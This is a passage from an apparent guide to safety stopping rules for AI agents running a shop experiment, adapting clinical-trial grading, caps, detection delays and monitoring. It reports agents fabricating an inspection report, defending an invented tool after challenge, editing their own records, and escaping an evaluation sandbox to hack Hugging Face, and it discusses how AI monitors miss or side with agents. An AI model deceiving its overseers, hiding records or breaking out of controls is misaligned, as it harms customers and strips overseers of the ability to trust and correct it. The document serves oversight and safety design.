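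The remaining judgement is whether the drug caused the event. An event counts as related to the drug if either the reporting doctor or the sponsor reasonably suspects a link, so the sponsor cannot dismiss a doctor's suspicion by disagreeing. An event that meets all three conditions is called a SUSAR, the term given in *Suspected Unexpected Serious Adverse Reaction (SUSAR)*, a glossary entry from ACRP, an association of clinical research professionals. Sponsors must report these events urgently.

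US rules for research on people use related tests. *Reviewing and Reporting Unanticipated Problems Involving Risks to Subjects or Others* (2007), from the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), interprets the health department's regulations and defines the problems that researchers must report promptly. Such a problem is unexpected in its nature, severity or frequency, is at least possibly related to the research, and suggests a greater risk of harm than was previously recognised. The rules apply to research that the department conducts or supports, so many agent experiments fall outside them. But they fit agent experiments better than the drug rules do, because OHRP counts economic and social harm as well as injury, and harm to others as well as to participants.

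Some of OHRP's examples involve no injury. In one, a pharmacy gives a participant ten times the planned dose without harm, and in another, a thief takes a laptop holding students' answers about their drug use. Researchers must report both because people were at greater risk than before. An expected event can also become reportable if it happens more often than predicted. In one example, investigators expected up to 5 per cent of patients with a new stent to need emergency surgery, and 10 of the first 20 did. In another, 2 of 25 patients had strokes, which was within the 5 to 10 per cent risk given in the trial's protocol, so the researchers had nothing extra to report.

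### What counts as a trigger event

A false statement is a claim of fact that the agent sends to an outsider, that the records contradict, and that a reasonable recipient could act on. To prove one, staff need the message as sent and a record showing that the claim was wrong at that time, such as an inventory file or a supplier's email. They do not need a full investigation before reporting it. The FDA likewise accepts an urgent report once it identifies a patient, a suspect drug, a source and an event that qualifies. A report from the shop run would need only the message, its recipient, the contradicting record and the name of whoever noticed.

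Opinions, such as "a lovely lamp", fall outside the definition, but "our best-selling lamp" is a claim someone can check. If the agent makes a claim about its own business that no record supports, such as having hundreds of happy customers, raters should treat it as false, because a true claim would have left a record. A statement that was false when sent counts even if the cause was a warehouse miscount, since the customer is misled either way. Staff can note the cause separately. A statement that was true when sent but became false later does not count.

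Omissions are harder to judge than false statements. Luna, for example, did not tell some job applicants that it was an AI. Experimenters can settle such cases beforehand by listing the facts the agent must disclose, such as that it is an AI and who runs it, and counting the omission of any listed fact as a false statement.

An unkeepable promise is a commitment to an outsider that the agent and the experimenters could not have carried out with the stock, money and authority they had on the day it was made. The proof is the promise itself and a record of what they had that day. The event dates from the promise, even if no one has been harmed yet. If the shop's agent quotes three weeks for delivery of lamps that no supplier has, staff who waited for the first missed delivery date would learn of the problem after three more weeks of sales.

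A promise that was sound when made but failed later, perhaps because a supplier closed, is part of ordinary trade. It becomes a trigger event if the agent doesn't tell the customer within, say, one working day of learning that it can't keep the promise. A delivery date counts as a promise even if the agent writes "should arrive", because customers plan around dates. A two-year guarantee from a shop that will close after eight weeks is unkeepable unless the experimenters have agreed to honour it. If they have not agreed but step in to help the customer anyway, the promise is still unkeepable, since the agent had no means of keeping it. If a promise is too absurd for anyone to rely on, such as an Andon Labs agent's offer to a customer of a Tesla pickup for $1, staff need only log it.

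Lost money means an outsider is out of pocket because of something the agent did or failed to do. Payment records usually prove the loss, but not always its cause. A parcel may arrive broken because the agent chose poor packaging or because a courier dropped it. Under the trial rule for cause, the loss should count if either of two raters reasonably suspects the agent. Losses from the experimenters' own float do not count, nor do losses by someone who was trying to trick the agent. An outsider's unpaid working time counts. If a supplier spends an afternoon preparing samples for an order the agent never had the money to place, the raters can value those hours at an ordinary wage.

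One message can fit all three definitions. If the agent writes "in stock, with you by Friday" and takes $50 for a lamp that does not exist, it has made a false statement and an unkeepable promise, and the customer has lost money. Raters should follow the Division of AIDS and record one event under the heading that gives the highest grade, noting the other headings beside it.

### Whether intent should matter

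These definitions don't include the agent's intentions. In ordinary usage, a lie requires an intention to deceive, so a rule against lies that leaves out intention needs to be justified.

The strongest reason not to require proof of intent is that intent rarely shows. Sage ran 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours and, as Tekofsky reports, never noticed an agent state in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then do so. She found many self-serving falsehoods but declined to call them lies because nobody could know the intent behind them. Andon Labs also finds deception hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness. An agent may say something false because the correct information is no longer in its context window (the limited amount of text it can take in at once) or because it forgot to check. A stopping rule that required proof of intent would almost never apply, and the agent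 would keep emailing people while staff debated its motives.

An agent can also invent a detail knowingly and later repeat it in good faith. OpenAI's o3, one of the Village's agents, made up a name and password when it got stuck opening a Twitter account. Tekofsky suspects that o3 tends to forget that such details are invented once its memory has been compressed. The person who receives a false detail is no better off if the agent has forgotten inventing it.

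Raters may also agree more easily on whether a statement is true than on where an error came from. In *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments*, agreement between people rating AI-written summaries was 0.65 for accuracy but only 0.36 for hallucinations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement varied a good deal from drug to drug, and fell below zero on accuracy for one newer drug, so the gap is suggestive at most.

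Still, experimenters can learn more about what the agent will do next from deliberate deception than from an honest mistake. If the shop's agent says a lamp is in stock because its inventory file is out of date, updating the file solves the problem. If the agent notes that there are no lamps and then tells the customer there are, updating the file won't help, and staff have reason to doubt what the agent reports to them too. Andon Labs found that its agents usually apologise and correct themselves when someone points out a false statement, so an agent that stands by one is more worrying. In almost all the deception it found, the agent made something up to please a customer, and the shop's agent will face eager customers every day.

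Both arguments can be respected if evidence of intent can pause a run but a lack of intent never excuses an event. Under a separate, lower threshold, one sign of intent pauses the run, however small the consequences and whether the agent was addressing an outsider or the experimenters. The sign has to be visible in the records. One sign is that the agent acknowledges in its reasoning that it has no basis for a claim, then makes the claim anyway. For example, an Andon Labs agent that had described a nonexistent pricing team was asked who set its prices. It noted in its reasoning that it had no names to give, then gave four. Another sign is that the agent defends a claim after someone has challenged it with good evidence. A third is that it alters or hides records of its own conduct, as the agent in AISI's tests did when it edited its earlier posts.

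A threshold this low could stop the shop constantly, so the experimenters should estimate how often it would pause the run before they start. Suppose, as before, that 1 per cent of the agent's 6,400 messages contain a false statement, which makes 64 over the eight weeks. If a false statement counted as intentional whenever the correct fact was somewhere in the agent's files, nearly every wrong answer about stock would pause the run, because the inventory is always in those files. That would happen more than once per working day. If a false statement counted only when the agent acknowledged the problem in its reasoning, and 1 in 20 met that test, the run would pause about three times. At two hours each, the pauses would take up 6 of its 160 hours.

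The narrower intent rule misses some false statements. Tekofsky thinks the Village agent whose notes recorded both Heifer's rejection and its supposed validation most likely held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. Another agent invented user numbers for the puzzle game and wrote in its reasoning only that such figures would "demonstrate relevance". Neither admitted that a claim was false. The ordinary definition of a false statement covers both cases, so leaving them out of the intent rule does little harm.

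The intent rule also depends on seeing the agent's reasoning. Andon Labs instructs its reasoning models to write a summary of their reasoning, but concedes that a more capable model could realise that people read the summary and leave out its real motives. The absence of any sign of intent should therefore never lower an event's grade.

### Four grades and four responses

The table gives a scale for the shop run. The dollar amounts and time limits are examples, and a semicolon means "or", as it does in the cancer list. The general tests column covers events that nobody defined in advance.

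| Grade and response | General test | False statement | Unkeepable promise | Lost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: log it | No outsider relied on it or lost anything that matters | It bounced; a reviewer blocked it; someone corrected it before anyone acted on it | The agent withdrew it before the outsider paid or changed plans | Up to $100, repaid within one working day |
| 2: log it and count it towards the statistical boundary | A small effect that an apology, correction or refund puts right | It arrived and stood uncorrected, at little or no cost to the recipient | The outsider paid or changed plans, and a refund or substitute puts it right | Up to $100, repaid within five working days |
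| 3: pause at once | A real cost that an apology, correction or refund does not fully put right; a risk to safety | The recipient made a costly decision because of it; it concerns safety, health or legal rights | The outsider turned down an alternative; the outsider missed a date that mattered | Over $100; any sum still unpaid after five working days |
| 4: pause at once, and end the run once a second rater confirms the grade | Serious or irreversible harm | Someone suffered injury, lasting loss of income or legal trouble | The outsider lost a job, a home or a business | A loss the experimenters cannot repay; lasting hardship |

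Staff will often not know whether a customer acted on a false statement. Under the rule for doubtful cases, they assign grade 2 to any uncorrected statement that someone may have relied on. They assign grade 1 only when the records show that the message never arrived or that a correction came in time.

A false statement about safety is grade 3 as soon as someone receives it, because waiting to see whether anyone is hurt would defeat the purpose of stopping. Grade 4 also pauses the run immediately, but the experimenters get a second opinion before ending it. The amounts in the last column apply to each outsider separately. If a hundred customers each lost $50 on a lamp and got refunds within the week, that would count as a hundred grade 2 events and no grade 3, even though they had lost $5,000 in total before the refunds. The experimenters therefore also need a cap on the total.

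Any scale like this will misgrade some events. In May 2026, physicians at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai warned that the newest version of the cancer side-effect scale may misclassify the severity of skin reactions (ecancer, *Dermatologists and oncologists call for overhaul of widely used cancer side-effect grading*, 2026). Experimenters should expect to revise their scale between runs but should never change it during one.

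### Grading four real cases

The fabricated inspection report came from an Andon Labs agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Lukas, from the company, asked for the vending machine's latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. In its reasoning, the agent noted that it did not have the file, considered making up a plausible link, and concluded, "we cannot guarantee it's real. But it's fine." It then sent a made-up link to the report, with a summary describing sound wiring and no fire hazards. It also said it had emailed him the full report, although it had just noted that it could not send email.

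Because Lukas works for the experimenters, the statement reached no outsider and is grade 1 in the table. The same reply to the host company's office manager would have been grade 3, as a false statement about safety. Even at grade 1, the intent rule pauses the run, because the agent's reasoning shows that it knew it had no report. The rule covers statements to the experimenters because they rely on the agent's reports to decide whether the shop is safe to keep open.

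The invented shopping tool is a more borderline case. An agent running on GPT-5 told Axel, another member of the company, that it used a script to fill an Amazon basket and stop just before payment. When he said he doubted the tool existed, it insisted that the script ran on a separate server where he could not see it. Asked for details, it gave a name, a list of inputs and an example. After he warned it about a possible shutdown, it agreed to stop using the script and moved on to the next order without admitting that the script had never existed.

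Nobody outside the company appears to have lost anything, so this is grade 1 again in the table. However, Axel asked whether the agent was lying "to all of us", which suggests that customers may have been reading the exchange. A customer who believed a basket was ready might have waited for it, which would make the claim grade 2 under the rule for doubtful cases. Andon Labs published none of the agent's reasoning from this exchange, so what the agent believed is unknown. But the agent defended the claim after someone with good reason to know had challenged it, which is enough for a pause under the intent rule.

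Two raters could reasonably disagree about how to grade an AI Village email telling a charity that Heifer was deploying the benefits tool worldwide. If the email bounced, as most did, it is grade 1. If it arrived, one rater might choose grade 2, because no recipient is known to have adopted the tool and a correction would have fixed the problem. Another might choose grade 3, because the email used Heifer's name after Heifer had declined, and Heifer could not easily find out who had read it. The higher grade applies, and the run pauses until someone has searched for other emails making the same claim.

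The thank-you emails that angered Rob Pike on Christmas Day fit none of the three definitions, so raters have to use the general test. An email that a stranger simply deletes is grade 1. One that provokes a complaint is grade 2, because it took time and attention that the recipient did not want to give. The AI Village would have had to count a single complaint but not pause for it. The list of defined events could be extended to include unsolicited email, but raters would still need the general test for events the longer list left out.

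### Two raters and a third

Even trained clinicians using a detailed scale often disagree. In *Reliability of adverse symptom event reporting by clinicians* (2011), Atkinson, Li and colleagues compared the grades that two clinicians independently gave the same patients on the same day. Agreement was moderate at best. Among patients with symptoms, the two grades differed by two points for 18 per cent of constipation ratings, 15 per cent of vomiting ratings and 8 per cent of nausea ratings. They think gaps of that size would probably affect treatment. On the shop run's scale, the same gap could separate an event that staff only log from one that pauses the run.

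Raters agree more readily that something happened than on how bad it was. When nurses, physicians and patients rated side effects in *Exploring differences in symptomatic adverse events assessment between nurses and physicians*, agreement fell for every pair once severity grades were counted. No nurse or physician gave a score above 2, but patients' scores went as high as 4. The patients used a different questionnaire, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that experimenters will tend to underrate harm to other people. Raters should start from the outsider's own account and depart from it only where the records contradict it.

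Raters will also disagree about cause. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, pairs of raters judged how likely it was that a drug had caused each of 48 reactions. They agreed exactly on 34 with one method and 22 with the other. With the first method, half of the 14 disagreements were between "possible" and "unlikely", the distinction that determines whether an event counts as possibly related. If one rater's suspicion is enough to count an event, those disagreements don't need to be settled.

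In *Interrater Reliability in Toxicity Identification*, two reviewers separately read 100 randomly chosen notes from radiotherapy visits, and a third settled their differences. The shop run can copy this procedure. The person on duty grades an event as soon as it comes to light and pauses the run if the grade is 3 or higher, without waiting for anyone. A second rater grades the event the same day without seeing the first grade. If the two grades differ, a third rater decides which one goes into the final record.

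Experimenters can measure agreement before the run by having both raters grade a rehearsal week of messages. The share of messages on which they agree is a poor measure, because most messages are fine. Suppose each rater flags 8 of 800 messages as false, and they have no flagged messages in common. They still agree on 784 messages, or 98 per cent.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by calculating (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Here each rater flags 1 per cent of messages, so they would agree by chance on 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.02 per cent. Kappa is about −0.01, which is no better than guessing. If the raters had flagged 6 of the same messages and 2 different ones each, they would agree on 99.5 per cent and kappa would be about 0.75. For the grades, a weighted version treats a disagreement between grades 1 and 4 as worse than one between 2 and 3.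 The shop run's experimenters might require a kappa of 0.7 in rehearsal, and rewrite whichever definition caused the most disagreements until they reach it.

The Division of AIDS tells a rater who is unsure between two grades to choose the higher one. The same reasoning applies when two raters disagree, because a needless pause delays the run by a few hours, while a missed grade 3 leaves the agent free to harm more people. If they are split between grades 3 and 4, the run stays paused until the third rater decides, because a grade 4 would end it permanently.

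Taking the higher of the two raters' grades also inflates the count of events, so the experimenters should grade the rehearsal messages the same way before deciding how many grade 2 events to tolerate. They should also keep both raters' original grades in the log.

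## Hard limits, and the harm done before anyone notices

The first grade 3 or grade 4 event pauses the shop run without a statistical test. A limit that works this way is called a hard limit. Hard limits suit events where a single case is reason enough to act. The records must show that the agent caused the event, and a repeat must be something the experimenters could not fully put right. Both conditions hold if the agent tells a customer that an unsuitable lamp is safe in a bathroom. If it calls a steel lamp brass, a refund fixes the error. The shop's agent may make errors that small in 1 per cent of its messages, and a hard limit on them would stop the run more than once a working day.

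Some events deserve a hard limit before anyone has lost anything. One sign of intent to deceive already pauses the run, and so should any attempt to get around a control, such as opening a second payment account or splitting a purchase to stay under the spending cap. The run should also pause if the logs stop arriving, because staff can no longer tell whether the agent is doing harm.

### Caps on money, messages and people

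The grades apply to each outsider separately, so the experimenters also need hard limits on totals. The table gives illustrative limits for the shop run.

| Hard limit | Figure for the shop run | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the agent | $2,000 over the run, $200 a day | The payment card |
| Money and goods owed to outsiders | $500 in total, $100 for any one promise | The checkout and the form for recording promises |
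| Messages to outsiders | 40 an hour | The mail server |
| Outsiders contacted for the first time | 10 a day | The mail server |
| Time without logs | 15 minutes | Software that halts the agent |

All of these controls sit outside the agent, so they hold even if it ignores its instructions.

The spending cap protects the experimenters' float, while the limit in the second row protects outsiders. It caps what the experimenters would owe, in money or goods, if the shop closed immediately. That total includes payments for goods that have not arrived, refunds due, unused credit and unpaid supplier bills. The experimenters should hold at least that much in a separate account that the agent cannot spend from.

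This protection also restricts how much the shop can sell. If parcels take a week to arrive, a $500 cap limits the shop to about $500 of orders a week, or $4,000 over the whole run. Experimenters who want a busier shop can raise the cap if they also raise the reserve behind it.

The cap on messages should depend on how quickly staff can check them. If staff look at the log every 15 minutes and will accept no more than five unseen messages, the agent may send only 20 an hour. The number of new people the agent contacts needs a separate cap, because 40 messages to one customer do less damage than 40 messages to 40 different strangers, each of whom might act on the same false claim.

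### What the delay adds

A limit stops a run only once someone, or some software, sees that the agent has reached it. The time between a trigger event and the moment when someone able to stop the run knows of it is the detection delay, and the agent keeps working throughout. The most harm that a limit allows is therefore:

harm allowed = the limit + (rate of harm × detection delay)

For messages, the second term is easy to calculate. The shop's agent sends up to 40 an hour, so up to 160 can go out unseen if someone checks after each four-hour session, compared with up to 10 if the delay is 15 minutes.

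| When someone finds out | Longest delay | Messages sent by then |
|---|---|---|
| At a check every 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 |
| At the end of each session | 4 working hours | 160 |
| At a weekend review | 1 week | 800 |
| When a customer complains that a lamp promised in three weeks has not come | 3 weeks | 2,400 |

A hard limit exists to bound the worst outcome, so experimenters should assume that all 160 unseen messages could repeat the same mistake from the agent's notes.

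Even a 15-minute delay is sometimes too long. On Christmas Day the AI Village agent emailed Rob Pike six minutes after typing his address, so a check every 15 minutes could have come too late. Where one message can do grade 3 harm, only an approval step is quick enough. But people who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. In the shop run, a person might approve safety advice and the first message to each supplier, and leave ordinary replies to the other checks.

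The same calculation works for money. Suppose the run pauses when outsiders are owed $500, and no single promise is worth more than $100. If software adds up the total after every tenth promise, one check could find $499, and ten more promises of $100 would bring the total to $1,499 before the next check. Checking after every promise would keep the total below $600. In general, the total stays below the cap plus the largest promise times the number of promises between checks. The reserve has to cover that amount rather than just the cap.

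Software can prevent the overshoot by checking each promise before it takes effect and blocking any that would take the total past $500. The shop then turns down some orders but does not need to pause, because the agent has not breached the limit. If the total still went past $500, the block would have failed, which would be reason enough to stop the run.

The agent works four hours a day, but its shop takes orders around the clock. If at 5 p.m. on Friday the agent lists a lamp that no supplier has, and two sell every hour at $50 each, customers will have paid $6,400 for 128 lamps by 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later. Pausing the agent over the weekend wouldn't stop the sales, because it isn't running then. A checkout that closes at the cap would stop them after ten lamps, or $500.

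### Credit for a fiftieth of its value

A spending cap would not have caught the danger at one vending business run by Andon Labs. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" when everything cost $1, including expensive special orders. One customer saw nothing he wanted and asked whether he could buy credit to use later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.

Another customer then asked for a thousand of those credits. At first the agent offered $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have cost the business nothing. When the customer told it to recalculate, it agreed to sell him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. Moments later it let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. Andon Labs puts the direct loss at $49,000.

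Someone then asked the agent whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, and it sent Andon Labs an urgent alert. It estimated that the goods it had sold would cost about $493,345, against $40 of revenue. The account still held about $1,001, and the agent counted the $1,000 sale as a major injection of cash. It eventually cancelled the Happy Hour orders.

The agent had spent almost nothing, and its own accounts showed more money than before, so a spending cap would not have triggered. A $500 cap on what it owed outsiders would have triggered after the tenth $50 credit sold for $1, but only if each credit counted at its full $50 value rather than the $1 paid. A cap on each promise matters as much, because a single sale created $50,000 of credit. A check after every promise would have caught that sale only once the total was a hundred times over the limit.

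Andon Labs could cancel the orders without much damage, partly because many of its customers were trying to trick the agents. The shop's customers would be strangers who had paid in good faith, and cancelling their credit would break a promise to them. Prevention therefore matters more in the shop run than it did in the vending business.

A promise is also harder to count than a payment, because an agent can make one in an ordinary sentence. Experimenters can require the agent to enter every credit, discount and guarantee in a form that records its value and rejects anything over $100. A reader can then look for promises that appear in an email but not in the form. If a promise's value is unclear, staff should use the higher estimate. Even an absurd offer, like the $1 Tesla, is a reason to check the agent before it makes a more believable one.

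### Small first batches

Caps limit the harm once a run is under way. Experimenters can also limit how many people a new agent reaches before they have seen what it does, as doctors learned to do after a drug trial in London in March 2006.

The trial was the first test in humans of TGN1412, an antibody designed to stimulate the immune system. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had appeared safe in animals. Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart, so they could treat the whole group in little more than an hour. Within 90 minutes of his infusion, each of the six men given the drug was suffering a violent immune reaction. All six went into intensive care with failing organs and survived.

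The staff had left gaps between volunteers, but they were shorter than the time the drug took to show its effect. If the staff had treated one man and waited a few hours, they would have had one critically ill patient instead of six. An expert group that the British government set up after the trial recommended giving new high-risk drugs to one person at a time and observing each for a suitable period before treating the next. The European Medicines Agency's guidance on first-in-human trials also advises researchers to start with a single person on the active drug, a practice called sentinel dosing.

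The shop run can do the same with its stock. In the first week the agent lists one lamp and sells it to one customer. Staff wait until the parcel has arrived and the customer has no complaint. In the second week the agent may serve five customers, and in the third twenty. After that only the ordinary caps apply. The wait has to last as long as the slowest harm takes to appear. Staff can find a false statement about stock within minutes, but they need a completed delivery to learn whether the agent's suppliers exist and its parcels arrive undamaged. If each stage takes a week, the shop runs at full size for five of its eight weeks.

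Small batches catch faults that affect almost everyone but often miss rarer ones. All six men reacted to TGN1412, so one would have been enough to reveal the danger. Suppose instead that the shop's agent lets down one customer in ten, independently. The first customer will have no problem 90 per cent of the time. All five customers in the next batch will have none 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), and all 26 customers across the three batches will have none about 6 per cent of the time. If the agent lets down one customer in a hundred, the three batches will miss the fault 77 per cent of the time.

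An agent can also change after it has passed. Unlike a drug, which stays the same from one volunteer to the next, the shop's agent adds to its notes every day, and the experimenters may give it a newer model. A new model, tool or kind of product should restart the run from the first batch.

### People and software that read the logs

Someone or something still has to detect the event. Staff can read the log, but at 30 seconds each, the shop run's 160 messages take 80 minutes. Reading each message and checking it against the inventory and the supplier's emails takes two minutes, or five hours and twenty minutes in total, which is longer than the session. Software should therefore compare claims about stock, price and delivery with the records, so that staff can concentrate on what can't be checked that way.

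Reading logs attentively for weeks is also hard. Mitchell and colleagues review decades of research on automation and argue that overseeing a system that usually works wears down the skills an overseer needs. People who only watch lose track of what the system is doing and are least ready to step in when they have to. This is a position paper based on other people's studies, many of them about people supervising their own coding agents, so we can't tell from it how fast a shop's log reader would tire. But the remedies it suggests, such as rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue, are easy to apply in a four-hour session.

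It also helps to check the agent's output as a customer would see it. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, studied silent failures, meaning errors that never reach a person in a form they can act on, in a system of AI agents that writes digests and analyses. A person reading the output as a user found about 70 per cent of them, noticing, for instance, that a digest looked shallow or that an analysis had never arrived. The system's more than 4,000 automated tests kept passing through most of these incidents, and people took between 13 hours and 60 days to find the failures. The system was Wu's own, and Wu and an AI assistant labelled the incidents without an independent rater, so the share could be quite different elsewhere. The result still gives the shop's staff a reason to browse the listings and place a test order every day, as well as reading the log.

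Andon Labs has described its monitoring in more detail than the other experimenters have. As of August 2025, its staff read almost every customer conversation, which they could do because there were only seven machines. The agents' reasoning, tool calls and messages to one another were too much to read by hand, so the company added two layers of AI monitoring.

In the first layer, AI models monitor the agents in real time and report clear misbehaviour or harmful content. To save money, each model sees only a short stretch of messages, and the stretches overlap so that an important exchange is not split between two of them. Andon Labs admits that this layer lacks context and often cannot verify whether an agent is telling the truth. In the second layer, the company periodically exports the agents' full history in much longer overlapping chunks and has a reasoning model look for misbehaviour.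 This layer can catch patterns that build up over days, but only after the fact.

The fast monitor has less context than the later reading, and neither reliably catches the shop run's most common error in time. If a customer asks whether a lamp is in stock and the agent wrongly says yes, a monitor with access to only those two messages can't detect the error. The later reading might catch it, but only after the customer has paid. Giving the fast monitor access to the inventory would allow it to catch many of these errors.

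Andon Labs does not report how often either layer raised an alarm, how many alarms were false, how long it waits between the later readings, or whether a monitor flagged the Happy Hour. The company says it learned of the problem when the agent asked for guidance.

Wu describes a similar monitor that applies five fixed rules, each based on a past incident, and passes anything suspicious to an AI model, which must quote its evidence word for word from the text. In tests, the rules caught all six examples of known failures and flagged none of four sound texts, but they missed all four examples of new kinds of failure. Of the 24 incidents in Wu's records, 16 left no evidence in the text, as when a program died silently. The monitor raised no alarms in twelve days of live use, but Wu does not count this as success because there may have been nothing to catch.

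The monitor itself failed silently ten times while Wu was developing it. It once read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete text and reported that the text was cut short. Wu had earlier found 67 automatic checks in the same system that had been running on empty input for months. Wu now tests each rule by switching it off and confirming that the incident it guards against gets through. The shop's staff could run a simpler test each morning, before the session opens, by sending the monitor a made-up message that offers a lamp they know is out of stock. If no alarm sounded, the agent would not start work.

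### The warning signs before the Hugging Face attack

A run can also continue even when its monitor works. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was a security evaluation, not a field experiment, but OpenAI has published an unusually exact record of what its staff saw and when.

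Around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the evaluation, found the message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic had knocked out an internal server, staff discovered that the agents had taken control of it. They took the server offline, fixed the weakness they had found, and resumed the security evaluations on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, more than six weeks after the internal team's first sighting.

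OpenAI records the advice of 27 June but not the reasons for it. It does explain part of the failure in July, when the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or understand the agents' messages to one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response. The staff on call had to judge each alert on its own, and no rule set in advance required a pause when agents reached the internet without permission.

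After the attack, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, another alert went off, this time about activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later, after the agents had read 956 stored secrets. The company did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until the next day. In the shop run, a delay of five and a half hours would last a whole session, and all 160 messages would go out.

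OpenAI has since set a limit of 30 minutes for its monitors to notify staff of worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building software to end an evaluation when nobody answers. The shop run can use the same default with a shorter time limit. If the person on duty has not cleared an alert within 15 minutes, software pauses the agent, which will have sent at most 10 more messages.

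OpenAI's plan relies heavily on AI models that read the agents' reasoning, and the investigation of the attack is some of the best evidence on how well such models do this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 agent logs, many millions of words long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Three researchers could not read it all, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. One agent left out a large amount of data when making a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of logs. The analysing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When one of the attacking agents submitted harmful code under an innocent description, the first AI reader did not make clear that this was malicious. A second reader then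 suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the code.

METR thinks a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work in the time available without AI. In *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) quotes the investigator Ryan Greenblatt, who found the AI analysis "often missing key details, wrong". Kahn concludes that monitoring agents' reasoning may not be a very effective defence.

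That goes somewhat further than the evidence. The investigators had to reconstruct a complicated series of events afterwards, whereas a monitor only has to alert a person to look. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew the details of that attack when it made the claim, and Wu's monitor also performed perfectly on failures it was built to recognise. The tendency to side with the agent is the more serious worry for live monitoring, because a monitor reading the shop agent's reasoning could accept its confident claim that the lamps are on their way.

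Experimenters can reduce that risk by having the monitor compare each message with the stock and payment records before it sees any of the agent's reasoning. They can also let the monitor raise alarms but never dismiss them. They should not lower a grade or count a day as clean because the monitor raised no alarm, and the person on duty should still read the messages.

### Complaints from outsiders

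Outsiders can notice harm without access to the logs. Hugging Face found the intrusion, shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. On 20 July it told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had noticed the harm a week before OpenAI did, but had not known whom to tell.

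Every message to the shop's customers names the person on duty. The experimenters also have to make sure that people see complaints, because those from the doctors who wanted mugs from Andon Market may have reached only the agent. In the shop run, staff should get a copy of every incoming message, and a complaint should start the same 15-minute clock as any other alert, even if it later proves mistaken.

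Complaints still come late, and some never come. A customer who bought a steel lamp as brass may never find out, and one who paid for a lamp that does not exist has no reason to complain until the delivery date passes. To learn of problems sooner, someone on staff other than the agent could write to the customer the day after each sale in the early batches, send the order details, and ask whether they match what the shop promised. With 26 customers in three weeks, that is about two messages a day.

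## Statistical boundaries for errors that are expected to occur

Human shop staff sometimes misquote delivery dates, and a customer who gets a prompt correction loses little. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the agent is expected to make 64 false statements. If each one paused the shop run for two hours, the pauses would take up 128 of its 160 hours. The experimenters would learn little about the agent, and customers would spend most of the eight weeks waiting for replies. A single grade 2 event therefore doesn't pause the run. The run pauses when the number of these events exceeds a limit that the experimenters set beforehand.

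A statistical boundary sets that number, which rises with the number of actions checked. In the shop run, staff draw 20 messages at random from each day's 160 and compare them with the inventory, the suppliers' emails and the payment records. At two minutes each, this takes 40 minutes. A message counts as false if it contains a false statement of grade 2. Staff also add any false message they learn of in another way, such as through a complaint. This makes needless pauses somewhat more likely, because complaints add false messages to the count but rarely true ones.

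### Choosing a tolerable and an unacceptable rate

Thall (2025), in *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials*, asks physicians to name the highest rate of severe side effects they would accept and a higher rate they would find unacceptable, such as 20 and 40 per cent. The acceptable rate is often the rate expected from the standard treatment, as Yao, Zhu and colleagues (2013) explain in *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials*.

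For the shop run, the closest equivalent of a standard treatment is an ordinary shop of the same size. Suppose the experimenters check a few hundred replies from such shops and find false statements in about 5 per cent. They can use that as the tolerable rate, since the agent's customers would then see no more errors than they would elsewhere. The unacceptable rate is a judgement about what customers should have to put up with, and the experimenters in this example choose 15 per cent. At that rate, a customer who exchanges five messages with the shop has a 56 per cent chance of getting at least one false statement, compared with 23 per cent at the tolerable rate.

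### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

If the experimenters compare the agent with the tolerable rate using a significance test at the 5 per cent level, they will get a false alarm 1 time in 20 when nothing is wrong, but only if they run the test once. If they run it every Friday, each additional test increases the overall chance of a false alarm.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how the chance of a false alarm grows with repeated looks at the data when two treatments are equally good. Testing at the 5 per cent level produces a false alarm 14 per cent of the time with five looks, 19 per cent with ten, and 53 per cent with 1,000. Someone who never stops looking is certain to find a "significant" difference eventually. The exact numbers apply to comparisons of two groups, but Pocock reports broadly similar results for other kinds of data.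 The shop's staff will check 800 messages over the run, so a 5 per cent test after each would be close to useless.

Trial investigators were making this mistake when Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials. In 33 of them, investigators had looked at the results while the trial was running, and most of the trials had no agreed rule for stopping.

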